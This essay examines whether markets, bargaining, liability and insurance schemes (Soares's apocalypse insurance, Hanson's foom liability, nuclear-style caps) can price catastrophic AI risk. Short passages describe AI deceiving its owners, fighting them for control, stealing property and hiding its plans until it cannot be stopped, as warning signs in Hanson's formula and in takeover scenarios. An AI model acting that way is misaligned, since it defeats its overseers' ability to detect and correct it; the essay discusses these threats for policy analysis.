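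Future people cannot bargain, however low transaction costs fall. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that they can't vote, buy insurance or sue either. The economic case for caution doesn't depend on them, though. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which it can be worth spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI even if future generations count for nothing.

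Paying for more safety testing would reduce some of the disagreement about the probability. A buyer and a seller who still disagree can sometimes make a deal, each acting on their own estimate. But the theorem guarantees an efficient result only if the parties know what is at stake. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) tries to relax that assumption by letting the parties learn over time. The rancher and the farmer can do this by counting the trampled rows every autumn and adjusting the price. Nobody can learn the frequency of extinction this way, and no amount of testing would supply the missing record.

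The finality of the loss has a similar effect, because people who sold their safety too cheaply could never renegotiate after a catastrophe. Finality alone doesn't rule out bargaining, since a test pilot can agree to risk his life for a salary. A commenter on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay about AI and markets by the economist James D. Miller, thought weak property rights were a more serious problem than transaction costs, because an AI that overthrew governments would also end the rights they enforce.

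Despite his confidence in AI agents, Krier doesn't think they could handle this kind of risk. He says that a technology that let one person threaten civilisation would be "not an externality to be bargained over", and leaves it to the state. He is thinking mainly of terrorists, who don't want to bargain. An AI developer might be willing to, so the obstacles above, more than the developer's attitude, are why his scheme can't handle the risk.

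### Who holds the right decides the outcome

Even if bargaining between one developer and one victim were free, the outcome would depend on who held the legal right, unlike in the cattle example. Suppose a project is worth $1 million to a company and has a 10% chance of killing a woman who lives nearby. She has $60,000. If the company has the right to proceed, she can offer it at most $60,000 to stop, so it refuses and goes ahead. If she has the right to be safe, she might ask for $5 million, or turn down any sum, and the company gives up. In both cases, neither side can improve on the result by trading.

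The difference arises because her savings limit what she can pay to avoid the risk, but not what she would demand for accepting it. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists the absence of such wealth effects among the theorem's assumptions. Wealth effects hardly matter for the farmer, who is bargaining over $3. Krier mentions another reason for a gap, the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to demand much more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. The gap is presumably enormous for a risk to everybody, whatever price each person would set. An AI developer therefore can't appeal to Coase to show that it makes no practical difference whether the law initially favors the developer or the public.

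Calabresi and Melamed suggest that efficiency still gives some guidance about where to start. The law should usually place the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In Coase's example this could well be the victim, a farmer who can put up a fence or leave the cattle's route unplanted. The people whom AI endangers can't protect themselves like this, while a developer can test its models, slow down or stop. This favours giving the right to the public, though the benefits people would lose if the developer stopped also count, and could be very large.

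### Property rules and liability rules

The state must also decide how to protect a right once somebody has it. Under what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the holder's consent if they pay an amount that a court or other public body sets. Either side could hold the right, and either rule could protect it, so there are four possibilities.

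| Who holds the right | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The developer may proceed only if everyone at risk agrees | The developer may proceed if it pays damages that a court sets |
| The developer | The public can stop the project only at a price the developer accepts | The public may stop the project if it pays compensation that a court sets |

Under a property rule, a project that endangers everyone needs unanimous consent if the public holds the right, so any one person can block it. If the developer holds the right instead, free riding among the public will probably let the project go ahead even when it does more harm than good. A country with no law on the subject is roughly in the second position.

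When there are many victims, the usual solution is a liability rule, which lets the injurer proceed and pay damages. Calabresi and Melamed point out that there would be hardly any driving if drivers had to buy permission in advance from everyone they might hit. But they don't think a thief should be able to keep what he takes by paying its market price, because he knew what he wanted and whose it was, and could have made an offer. An AI developer knows exactly whom it is endangering, as the thief does, but like the driver it can't negotiate with all of them, which is a reason to use a liability rule. However, damages work only if the court can set a reasonable figure and the developer can pay it to somebody, and neither is possible if the harm is extinction.

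Under the remaining possibility, the public may stop the project but must compensate the developer. This is close to Nozick's principle of compensation, though Nozick would require compensation for less of the developer's loss. Calabresi and Melamed think courts are badly suited to dividing the cost among thousands of beneficiaries, and that legislatures are more likely to arrange the payment.

Calabresi and Melamed also discuss inalienable rights, which people may not sell. One reason to make a right inalienable is that its sale would injure so many outsiders that no buyer could afford to compensate them all. Forbidding the sale is then simpler and less wasteful than setting up a system to calculate the price. Libertarians tend to dislike limits on what adults may sell, but the purpose here is to protect outsiders, not to protect people from their own choices. This is probably the best economic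 argument for banning a project that might kill everyone. It does require lawmakers to be fairly sure that the harm outweighs the benefit, which developers dispute.

### Why profit and politics both neglect the risk

Miller took his doctorate at the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. He thinks markets have made most people in developed countries richer than medieval kings, but are also probably leading to an AI that kills everyone. His essay starts with a noisy bakery and makes the problem harder in stages. The baker can offer the neighbours free bread, or the ones who mind the noise can move. If he pollutes a whole city, he can't bargain with every resident, but a city government can measure the air and make rules. This has worked reasonably well in rich countries. If the pollution is global, governments have to cooperate, which they do badly.

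Next, Miller supposes that the pollution brings benefits now and does its damage later. A homeowner who plans to sell this year will still repair a roof due to fail in ten years, because buyers will pay more for the house. Politicians have no resale value to protect, and voters, who know that one vote changes little, don't hold them to account for the distant future. Finally, Miller supposes that people disagree about whether the pollution is harmful at all, nobody knows when its effects will arrive, and politicians don't understand how it works. He thinks this describes the existential risk from AI.

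AI companies expect trillions of dollars in profit. Each fears that its rivals will overtake it if it slows down, and an employee who resigns expects somebody else to take the job. Miller concludes that everyone involved could see the danger and be willing to give up a good deal of wealth to reduce it, yet still carry on. This excuse is weaker for the people in charge because, as one reader objected, the head of an AI company decides where its money goes, so an executive who expected disaster could do much more than an engineer who quits.

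*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues that governments and firms may both rationally do too little to prevent harms that cross borders, because each relies on others to bear the risk. If that is right, it weakens the case for having the state take over where the market fails. Miller suggests letting AI companies collude. Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade rarely meet without conspiring to raise prices, and Miller hopes that such a conspiracy would slow the race. He admits that the companies could become dangerously powerful. A commenter added that each company would have a large incentive to cheat.

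### Whether the cure is worth it

Coase would not have concluded from this that governments should step in. He described government as a kind of "super-firm" that can avoid the market, can use the police and has no competitors. Its rules, he said, come from fallible officials under political pressure and apply even where they make no sense. He thought doing nothing about a harmful effect would often be better, because regulating it would cost more than it saved. Pigou had doubts too. According to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*, he didn't trust politicians to calculate the taxes correctly, and expected them to write loopholes for favoured groups.

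Coase's warning applies to AI, but it is a reason to compare the cost of regulation with the cost of the harm and doesn't settle which is greater. He also wrote that regulation is especially likely to help when a harm affects many people and private bargaining is expensive, as with smoke. Catastrophic AI risk affects more people than any smoke does. Doing nothing is sensible when rules would cost more than the harm, but the larger the expected loss from AI, the harder it is to show that they would.

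Economists of the Austrian school, such as Hayek and Rothbard, have a more basic objection to Pigou's tax, which is that nobody has the figure needed to set it. They hold that costs are subjective, and that people reveal them only through what they choose to buy and sell. A man with no sense of smell loses nothing when a rendering plant opens next door, but he will claim a loss if he can be compensated for it. Krier uses Hayek's version, that no planner can gather the local knowledge spread among millions of people.

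Danger is somewhat easier to price than smells. Leigh explains that economists look at what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If people will typically pay $10,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a life for policy purposes is about $10 million. But those people were paying to make themselves a little safer in a world that would continue without them, so their choices may be a poor guide to the value of preventing everyone's death. The Austrian objection is therefore strong against a precise tax on extinction risk. It is less effective against a ban on very large risks, because we can be confident that people would together charge more than a developer could pay to impose such a risk, even without knowing each person's price.

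Many libertarians, like one of Soares's readers, worry less about measuring real externalities than about invented ones. Religious conservatives could forbid gay sex on the grounds that God might send a hurricane to punish the whole city, and environmentalists could forbid hamburgers because of the climate. The reply in that discussion was that someone who denies that sex causes hurricanes is disputing a fact, whereas someone who admits that his litter harms wildlife but refuses to pay for clearing it up is trying to escape a cost. A free society needs courts to settle disputes about cause and effect, and people who respect the rulings even when they disagree.

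Courts could reject the hurricane in this way, but causation isn't the only problem. As Volokh points out, some people really are unhappier because others take drugs or because somebody builds on the Grand Canyon, and any human activity can have external costs of that sort. A libertarian court would need a second test, such as Nozick's rule that upsetting others is never enough to justify a ban. Catastrophic AI risk easily passes that test, because the danger is that people will be killed, not just upset. Causation is harder to establish. Courts are used to deciding what caused a fire after it has burned, but here they would have to decide what a machine might do before anyone has built it, with expert witnesses on both sides.

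## Why catastrophe cannot be insured, and the proposal to pay people in advance

Many libertarians would rather have courts make AI companies pay after an accident than have any system of permits. A court could then wait for the accident instead of predicting what an unbuilt machine might do. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* reports.

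The approach works well for most dangerous activities. To explain why, Soares imagines a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing ten times the damage they can pay for. Suppose each owns $1 million and an accident costs $10 million. If everyone puts $100,000 into a common fund, the fund can pay for the one accident they should expect. The victim gets full compensation, and all hundred can do work that none could have risked alone. If the fund charges careful members less, everyone also has a reason to be careful.

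A hundred members is too few in practice, because the chance of two or more accidents is about one in four. An insurer with a million members can predict its total losses much better, as long as one member's accident doesn't make another's more likely. Insurance doesn't work for a catastrophe if the company and its insurer can't pay, if everyone claims at once, or if nobody is left to claim.

### When the company cannot pay

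A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it can pay for, so the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a project with a 90% chance of earning $6 billion and a 10% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The shareholders can expect $5.4 billion in profit, minus $1 billion for the 10% chance of losing their $10 billion, which leaves them $4.4 billion ahead. If they had to pay for all the damage, they would expect to lose $4.6 billion. The $9 billion difference is the expected loss to strangers.

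This is what Soares means by calling limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, a "risk subsidy". A bank that lends to the company can charge more interest because of the rule, but the strangers have no contract with the company and can't charge anything. If the company had to insure the $90 billion it couldn't pay, a fair premium would be $9 billion, and the shareholders would cancel the project.

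There is some evidence that firms take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found this, and also found that compulsory insurance can help. The insurance has to be compulsory because no firm gains by insuring against damages it would never pay.

Trout asks whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers can cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups probably couldn't, and OpenAI might have to raise the money from investors frightened by a recent disaster. Trout concludes, with some surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion,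 in reserve.

That conclusion holds for accidents of about that size. If an AI killed a tenth of humanity and a court valued each life at $1 million, the damages would be $800 trillion. Property and casualty insurers in the United States have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Every AI company, and any insurer it could hire, would be judgment-proof against a loss that large.

### When everyone claims at once

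Some losses are hard to insure even when the insurer is rich. In *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, part of a mailing-list argument about whether a libertarian society could defend itself against asteroids, Sullivan (2011) pointed out that insurers prefer small, frequent disasters that average out, and avoid those that strike many people at once. A company that insures a thousand houses in a thousand towns can predict roughly how many will flood. If all the houses stand beside one river, the company will pay no claims for years and then go bankrupt when the river floods them together.

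Like floods that hit every house beside a river, AI failures can cause many losses at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could bring claims from thousands of its users in the same week. They also warn that insurers tend to withdraw after such a shock. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, construction projects stalled and airlines grounded planes. If insurers reacted the same way to an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage, it could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

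*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from Berliner's 1982 conditions for insurability, which include a limit on the possible loss and some way to assess its probability and severity. Catastrophic AI risk meets neither condition. Even for smaller accidents, past claims are a poor guide, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. If an insurer waited for ten years of records, most of them would describe systems no longer in use.

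Insurers have ways to stretch these limits. AI developers could share one another's losses by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments can also step in, as they already do for nuclear accidents, where *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the state as sometimes acting as the reinsurer of last resort. A government can tax people unharmed by a disaster to help its victims. Libertarians will notice that this brings back Soares's subsidy, since taxpayers cover what the company can't. It also works only if the disaster leaves most people unharmed.

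### When nobody can claim

When Soares suggested that AI developers should insure against destroying the world, people objected that any insurer would sell such a policy for almost nothing, since it would never have to pay.

Insurance can therefore make the incentives worse. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people. At $1 million a life, the fair premium is $10 billion. If the developer changes the design so that the same accident would kill everyone, the fair premium falls to zero, because no one would be left to make a claim. Ordinary damages have the same defect, so Sacks's answer doesn't cover extinction.

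### Apocalypse insurance

Soares proposes that developers pay people before any catastrophe happens. He suggests using large prediction markets, in which people bet real money, to estimate how likely a developer is to kill everyone. The developer would then immediately pay every person it endangers enough to compensate them for bearing that risk. Better precautions would reduce the payment, recklessness would make it unaffordable, and a developer that couldn't pay would have to stop.

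Soares calls the present situation theft. If a man takes a 1% chance of destroying your $10,000 car for his own profit, and has no money to replace it, he costs you $100 on average, the same as if he had taken $100 from your wallet. Soares describes keeping the winnings from such a gamble while others bear the losses as "theft with extra steps". He does not object to people taking risks when they can cover the losses, as an airline does if it can pay for any damage its planes cause when they crash.

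The comparison with theft should have some force even for Rothbardians. They could answer that nobody has taken anything if the car survives, but they would presumably not let a stranger bet their savings at a casino and return the money if he won.

One commenter objected that something which pays out in advance isn't insurance. That is right, and Soares describes the payment in two different ways. He first says there is presumably some sum for which each person would accept the risk, which makes the payment a purchase that anyone can refuse. He also says premiums would be proportional to the risk multiplied by the "cosmic endowment", meaning everything humanity might one day do with the universe, and mentions actuaries working out the figures. In that version, somebody else sets the amount, and people are paid whether or not they agree. The first version respects consent, but a single refusal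 can block it. The second could work without unanimous agreement, but it is a liability rule with the payment made in advance, and Nozick's followers would have the same objections to it as to any other rule of "cross and pay".

### What it would cost

If we assume for simplicity that people would accept a small risk of death at a rate of $1 million per life, each person would have to be paid $10,000 to accept a 1% risk. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, most of a year's world economic output.

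| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| 0.38% | $3,800 | $30.4 trillion |
| 1 in 16,000 | $62.50 | $500 billion |
| 1 in a million | $1 | $8 billion |

If a company could raise $500 billion, it could therefore buy permission for a risk of only about 1 in 16,000. The price per life is also low. At the $10 million Leigh uses for policy purposes, every payment would be ten times larger, and $500 billion would buy permission for a risk of 1 in 160,000. These figures assume the price rises in proportion to the risk, which is reasonable for small risks. For large ones, this assumption understates what the developer would have to pay, because someone who accepts $10,000 for a 1% chance of death would probably not accept $500,000 for a 50% chance.

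The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a lower estimate in the discussion of Soares's post. He started with a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a forecast by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. He valued the world at 20 times its annual output and spread the cost over 77 equal yearly payments, which gave about $100 billion a year. His arithmetic is right. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the world is worth $2,000 trillion, and 0.38% of that is $7.6 trillion, or $99 billion a year for 77 years.

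The AI industry could conceivably pay that. But Alexander says his valuation is a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. It works out at $250,000 a person, and at $1 million a person the annual bill would be about $395 billion. Equal annual payments are also a problem if the danger comes early. If nearly all of the 0.38% risk falls within the next ten years, a developer that pays in instalments until 2100 will have paid only about an eighth of the price by the time the danger is over. To pay in advance, as Soares requires, it would owe $760 billion a year for ten years, even on Alexander's valuation.

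Alexander thought the result "so Pascalian as to be almost cheating". On the same figures, anybody with more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. He allowed that his intuitions about such small numbers might be wrong. The bill seems less absurd given who would receive it, since a laboratory that breeds dangerous viruses may well have a detectable chance of destroying the world and a baker does not. The more serious worry is that nobody can tell 1 in 25 million from 1 in 25 billion, so the official who picks the number could ruin almost any laboratory. Soares accepts that many risks are too small to be worth billing for, which would spare the baker, but somebody would still have to decide about the laboratory.

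### Paying with the benefits of AI

An AI company might say it will pay in kind, with cures, cheap goods and a share of a much richer world. Soares partly agrees. He would let developers pay with fractions of the value their technology captures, and borrow against future success.

In theory, this could pay for the risk. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise permanently raises world output by 10%, or $10 trillion a year. At Alexander's multiple of 20, that gain is worth $200 trillion, and the price of the risk is $80 trillion. The company could hand over less than half of the gain and everyone might welcome the deal. Payment can depend on the project succeeding, as it depends on winning when people buy lottery tickets, provided the promised share is large enough to make up for the chance of getting nothing.

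But Soares asks how much of the gain comes from the company. If a more careful rival would produce the same technology five years later, the company adds only the first five years of benefits, worth at most $50 trillion, and can no longer afford to pay for the risk. This is a problem for developers who say that AI is inevitable, because the more confident they are that somebody else would build it, the less they have to offer in exchange for building it dangerously now.

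It is also unclear whether the future belongs to AI companies to give. Alexander imagined OpenAI compensating people by raising humanity's share of the universe from 90% to 91%, and he called this "such a big loophole as to make the plan almost worthless". The offer looks generous only if one assumes that the universe belonged to OpenAI at the start. If a burglar empties a house and returns nine tenths of the contents, the owner does not owe him thanks, and returning a little more would not compensate the family for the danger he put them in. Such a promise might also be impossible to enforce, since a company that controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore any court.

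Commenters also considered payment in extra years of life. Whether someone should accept that offer depends almost entirely on how much she cares about the distant future. Suppose she has 60 years left and is offered 5,000 years if AI goes well and immediate death if it doesn't. If she values every year equally, she should accept up to a 98.8% chance of death. If she values each year 5% less than the one before, the years after the sixtieth add so little that she should refuse any chance of death above about 5%. Neither discount rate is irrational, so developers can't use the size of the benefit to show that everybody ought to agree.

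In reply to Alexander, Soares conceded that the scheme was underspecified and said he hadn't meant it as a policy. He was defending the claims that risking other people's property without being able to cover the loss is an indirect kind of theft, and that when the loss would kill everyone, the payment has to go to individuals beforehand. Alexander's objections don't refute either claim, but they make it hard to say what a developer would have to pay for the risk to no longer count as theft.

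### People who won't sell, and a price nobody can discover

A commenter on the post said he would currently accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but wouldn't accept it for any amount if he had $50 million. One rich person who feels this way could therefore stop a developer. The same commenter noted that as the danger gets larger and closer, there may be no payment that anyone ought to accept. Money is worth only what a person can do with it before dying, so $1 million is not much use to someone who will probably die within months.

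Soares could reply that if no sum is enough, the developer should not take the risk. That seems right for a large risk. But someone who refuses any sum for a 1% risk may also refuse any sum for a one-in-a-billion risk, and a scheme that treats every refusal as final will forbid both.

Alexander and others also doubted that the scheme could find the right price. An ordinary insurer that charges too little loses money and learns from it, but no insurer could learn this way from the end of the world. Prediction markets have a similar flaw, because a person who bets on extinction and wins can't collect.

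One possible solution is a bet in which the pessimist gets the money first. Suppose $100 invested safely will grow to $150 in ten years. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that the world will end by then should be willing to take $100 now and promise to repay as much as $200, because they see only a 75% chance of having to repay it. The repayments people agree to would partly reflect how likely they think extinction is, but also how badly they need cash and whether they expect to default. Alexander mentioned such a bet but couldn't work out how to turn it into a price for insurance. Another commenter thought there was a more basic problem, which is that no probability exists that both sides would have to accept.

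### Charging for near misses

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes charging developers for accidents that resemble the early stages of an extinction, which avoids having to estimate the probability of extinction itself. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wants a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and impose little burden if it isn't. He reasons that for every AI that killed everybody, many others would probably have tried something similar and failed. If these near misses are very expensive, developers will work to avoid them, which should also make extinction less likely.

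Liability would be strict, and the damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

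Suppose that *M* is $10 million, *F* is 3, and an AI does $20 million of harm. The owner pays $270 million if there were two warning signs and about $21.9 billion if there were six. Even if the harm were close to zero, the owner would pay $7.3 billion for six signs, because *M* keeps the payment from falling to zero when luck prevents harm. Since few companies could pay such sums, Hanson would require them to carry insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls the top foom doomer, said he could imagine the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

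The scheme suits libertarians better than apocalypse insurance does, because nobody pays until something has gone wrong and a court can examine what happened. Somebody still has to choose *M* and *F*, and a high enough *F* would amount to a ban. The scheme's main weakness is that it assumes smaller failures will come before a catastrophe. Hanson's own description of foom includes an AI that hides its plans until its owners can no longer stop it. Developers will get plenty of expensive warnings if AIs that are bad at hiding their plans are caught often, but they will get none if the first AI to try is already good at it.

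A reply with the same title on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Foom Liability* (2023), proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The blogger guesses that this would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, since no company could pay for extinction, but thinks a tenth may be enough. He doesn't expect a laboratory to train a system that it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone. He worries about an overconfident laboratory whose insurer sees a 5% chance of a minor war when the real danger is extinction. He thinks such a laboratory would ignore warnings about extinction but might respond to an insurance premium.

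Even so, he gives the requirement only a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit. He thinks the most likely result, at 55%, is a leaky ban, in which startups find ways to build dangerous systems that don't meet the legal definition. Some countries might also let fly-by-night insurers sell policies that would never pay. He gives a 10% chance to the outcome he hopes for, in which insurers at first want more than $10 billion for a policy, a year later one sells for $5 billion, and six months after that several sell for $3 billion, as the laboratories learn to show that they are safe.

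### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest example of an industry that insures against disasters larger than its companies could pay for. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends that AI liability copy three features of nuclear liability: it is strict, it is capped, and it is exclusive, so victims claim from one party and don't have to sue every supplier. Nuclear operators must also carry insurance, and the government covers losses that insurers can't.

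Bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a legal cap on liability need not encourage carelessness. Trout argues that a cap well above a company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes the company responsible for more damage than it otherwise would be. Without a cap, premiums on such uncertain risks would be prohibitive. Trout also suspects that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would reduce AI development without making the remaining development any safer.

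A $200 billion cap may be sensible for a disaster at one city or one power grid, but at $1 million a life it would cover only one part in 40,000 of the loss from extinction. A developer with a 1% chance of killing everyone would treat the risk as a cost of $2 billion, when the expected loss to the public was $80 trillion. Even the $2 billion figure assumes that someone would survive to collect damages. Trout defends the cap partly on the grounds that AI will benefit people who don't pay for it. Soares would count those benefits as something the developer may offer in exchange for the risk, not as a reason to excuse it from paying.

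Nuclear insurers have also been useful as inspectors. They have few accidents to learn from, so they employ specialised engineers who look for faults in the plants and tell operators how to fix them. One insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also carries out inspections. When the managers of one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Libertarians who dislike government inspectors can point to this as a strong example of private inspection, although the companies also knew that the government would act if they didn't.

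### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can also make people careless. A commenter on Soares's post, who had worked in law and insurance, described a furniture mover who ruined a family's heirlooms and didn't apologise, since there was insurance for that sort of thing. After many months the insurer paid almost nothing, because the heirlooms had no market value.

Trout's 2025 article examines when insurers' inspections reduce risk more than the carelessness that insurance encourages increases it, and finds that insurers can do most about rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. When a product injures its buyers, other customers go elsewhere, so the company already has a reason to be careful. Outsiders have no business to withdraw, and managers who expect to leave in a few years tend to neglect disasters that will probably happen after they have gone. A yearly premium makes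 them consider those disasters now. Insurers do much less about deliberate misuse.

Competing insurers may underprice a risk to win customers, and none of them wants to pay for safety research that its rivals can use. Trout would therefore have the law push the leading AI companies towards a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, that covered only catastrophes. Free-market economists may dislike a legally encouraged monopoly, but competition could leave the risk underpriced. The law would also forbid the companies to rely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because premiums paid to a captive never leave the company.

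Insurers are some way from playing this role. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars could be available for AI agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI, so this optimism is to be expected, but survey results give less reason for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed that their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

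None of this insures against extinction, which Trout considers obviously beyond commercial insurers. Like Hanson, Trout hopes that precautions against smaller disasters will also prevent the largest one. For the risk that remains, Trout (2024) would have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and the efficiency of the methods. The fee is a Pigouvian tax and could fund safety research. It would be much easier to administer than Soares's payments, since it requires billing a handful of companies instead of paying eight billion people. A strict libertarian would object that those people never authorised any government to sell the right to endanger them.

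## The reply that the risk is speculative

Many libertarians reply that the risk is speculative, and that nobody should lose the freedom to build something because of other people's speculation. Insurers won't cover extinction, partly because they can't estimate its probability, and these libertarians think governments should be just as reluctant to act on it.

Someone who calls AI risk speculative may mean that its probability is tiny, that nobody knows the probability, that nobody has shown how AI would kill everyone, or that the harm is too remote to justify force today. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different answers. Even with evidence that the probability isn't tiny, for example, a court would still have to decide how near a danger must be before it may act.

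### A tiny probability

Broughel's warning about Pascal's mugging concerns tiny probabilities. In the story behind the name, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised sum until even a minute chance that he is honest seems to make the deal worthwhile. The trick works because the mugger can always name a bigger number.

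Broughel worries that people use extinction in the same way to shut down debate, since almost any expense looks worthwhile if it removes even the remotest chance of it. He asks for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed remedy would solve it, instead of a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He adds that there may be good reasons to spend a great deal if such evidence turns up.

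That is sensible advice about a one-in-a-trillion danger, but most people who have published an estimate of the danger from AI put it much higher. The lowest of the figures below is the superforecasters' 0.38%, which Scott Alexander used to price apocalypse insurance. Matthew Petti reported in Reason in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the company's product has a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, recalls an estimate by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, gives one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

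| Who | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI apocalypse | 0.38% | Before 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | 10% | Ten years |
| Lina Khan | Cataclysmic event | About 15% | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | 25% | Not stated |

Even the lowest figure is about 1 in 260. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so the case for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on multiplying a minuscule probability by an enormous loss, as Pascal's mugging does.

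The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and different periods. A future could go really badly without everybody being killed, so Amodei's 25% doesn't contradict Hubinger's 10%. If the danger is spread evenly over time, Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk about 210 times as high as the superforecasters' estimate. If the superforecasters expected nearly all the danger within the ten years Hubinger's estimate covers, the ratio falls to 26.

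The superforecasters also made their estimate in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they had seen much less of what AI can do. They earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Hubinger knows the systems far better. But people who already think AI might kill everyone are especially likely to take jobs in AI safety, so agreement among them is weaker evidence. Petti thinks that many researchers at the leading companies and many of their gloomiest critics share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. If he is right, a hundred such estimates may be little better evidence than one. That would justify giving the insiders' figures less weight, but it doesn't show that the true probability is tiny.

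### An unknown probability

A more cautious sceptic says that nobody knows the probability. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, takes roughly this position in a February 2026 commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He doesn't argue that catastrophe is unlikely. He complains that in public debate people focus on p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and on equally extreme promises of abundance, while they neglect duller questions, such as how schools should teach writing and whether licensing boards should accept AI-assisted credentials. Frazier recommends "humility about forecasts", pilot programmes, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and politicians who can admit that a policy failed and change it.

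This method works well when people can correct their mistakes. A school that adopts a bad policy on chatbots can try another one next year. Nobody can revise a policy after extinction, and Broughel acknowledges that society may have only one chance to respond correctly to an existential risk. Frazier's method might still help people who fear AI more than he does. A two-year restriction on the most powerful systems, renewable only if a review found good reason to extend it, would also be an experiment, and a country could recover from it if it proved to be a mistake.

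If nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, developers don't know that it is low. But ignorance isn't evidence of danger, and banning everything with unknown risks would stop nearly all new technology, as Warren feared. The useful question is whether evidence can be strong enough to act on without a numerical estimate.

Courts have sometimes acted to prevent harm that might never occur. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a chemical-waste landfill in the village of Wilsonville, even though the state had licensed it. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground might sink and release the chemicals, or that the chemicals might react and explode. The judges weighed this testimony without calculating the probability of either disaster.

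Companies also mention unmeasured dangers when they sell shares. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry could underwrite. This is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, because companies list many remote dangers to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But prospective investors can respond to the warning by not buying shares, while people who never invested face the same danger and can't opt out of it.

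### An unproven route to disaster

A sceptic may instead ask exactly how AI would kill everyone. Petti lists four assumptions behind the usual scenarios. The first is that AI could outcompete people at all kinds of tasks, when it might keep its "jagged intelligence", superb at some things and poor at others. The second is that self-improving AI would set off an uncontrollable "intelligence explosion". The third is that something could become smarter than humans while remaining fixated on an arbitrary, destructive goal. The fourth is that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human will and the ordinary workings of economies and societies.

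These are fair questions, and they help explain the forecasts. Suppose that extinction requires all four assumptions to be true, and that someone gives each a 25% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance of extinction is then about 0.39%, almost the same as the superforecasters' figure. If someone else gives each assumption 56%, the chance is just under 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. So two people can differ 26-fold on the chance of extinction even if neither holds an extreme view of any step.

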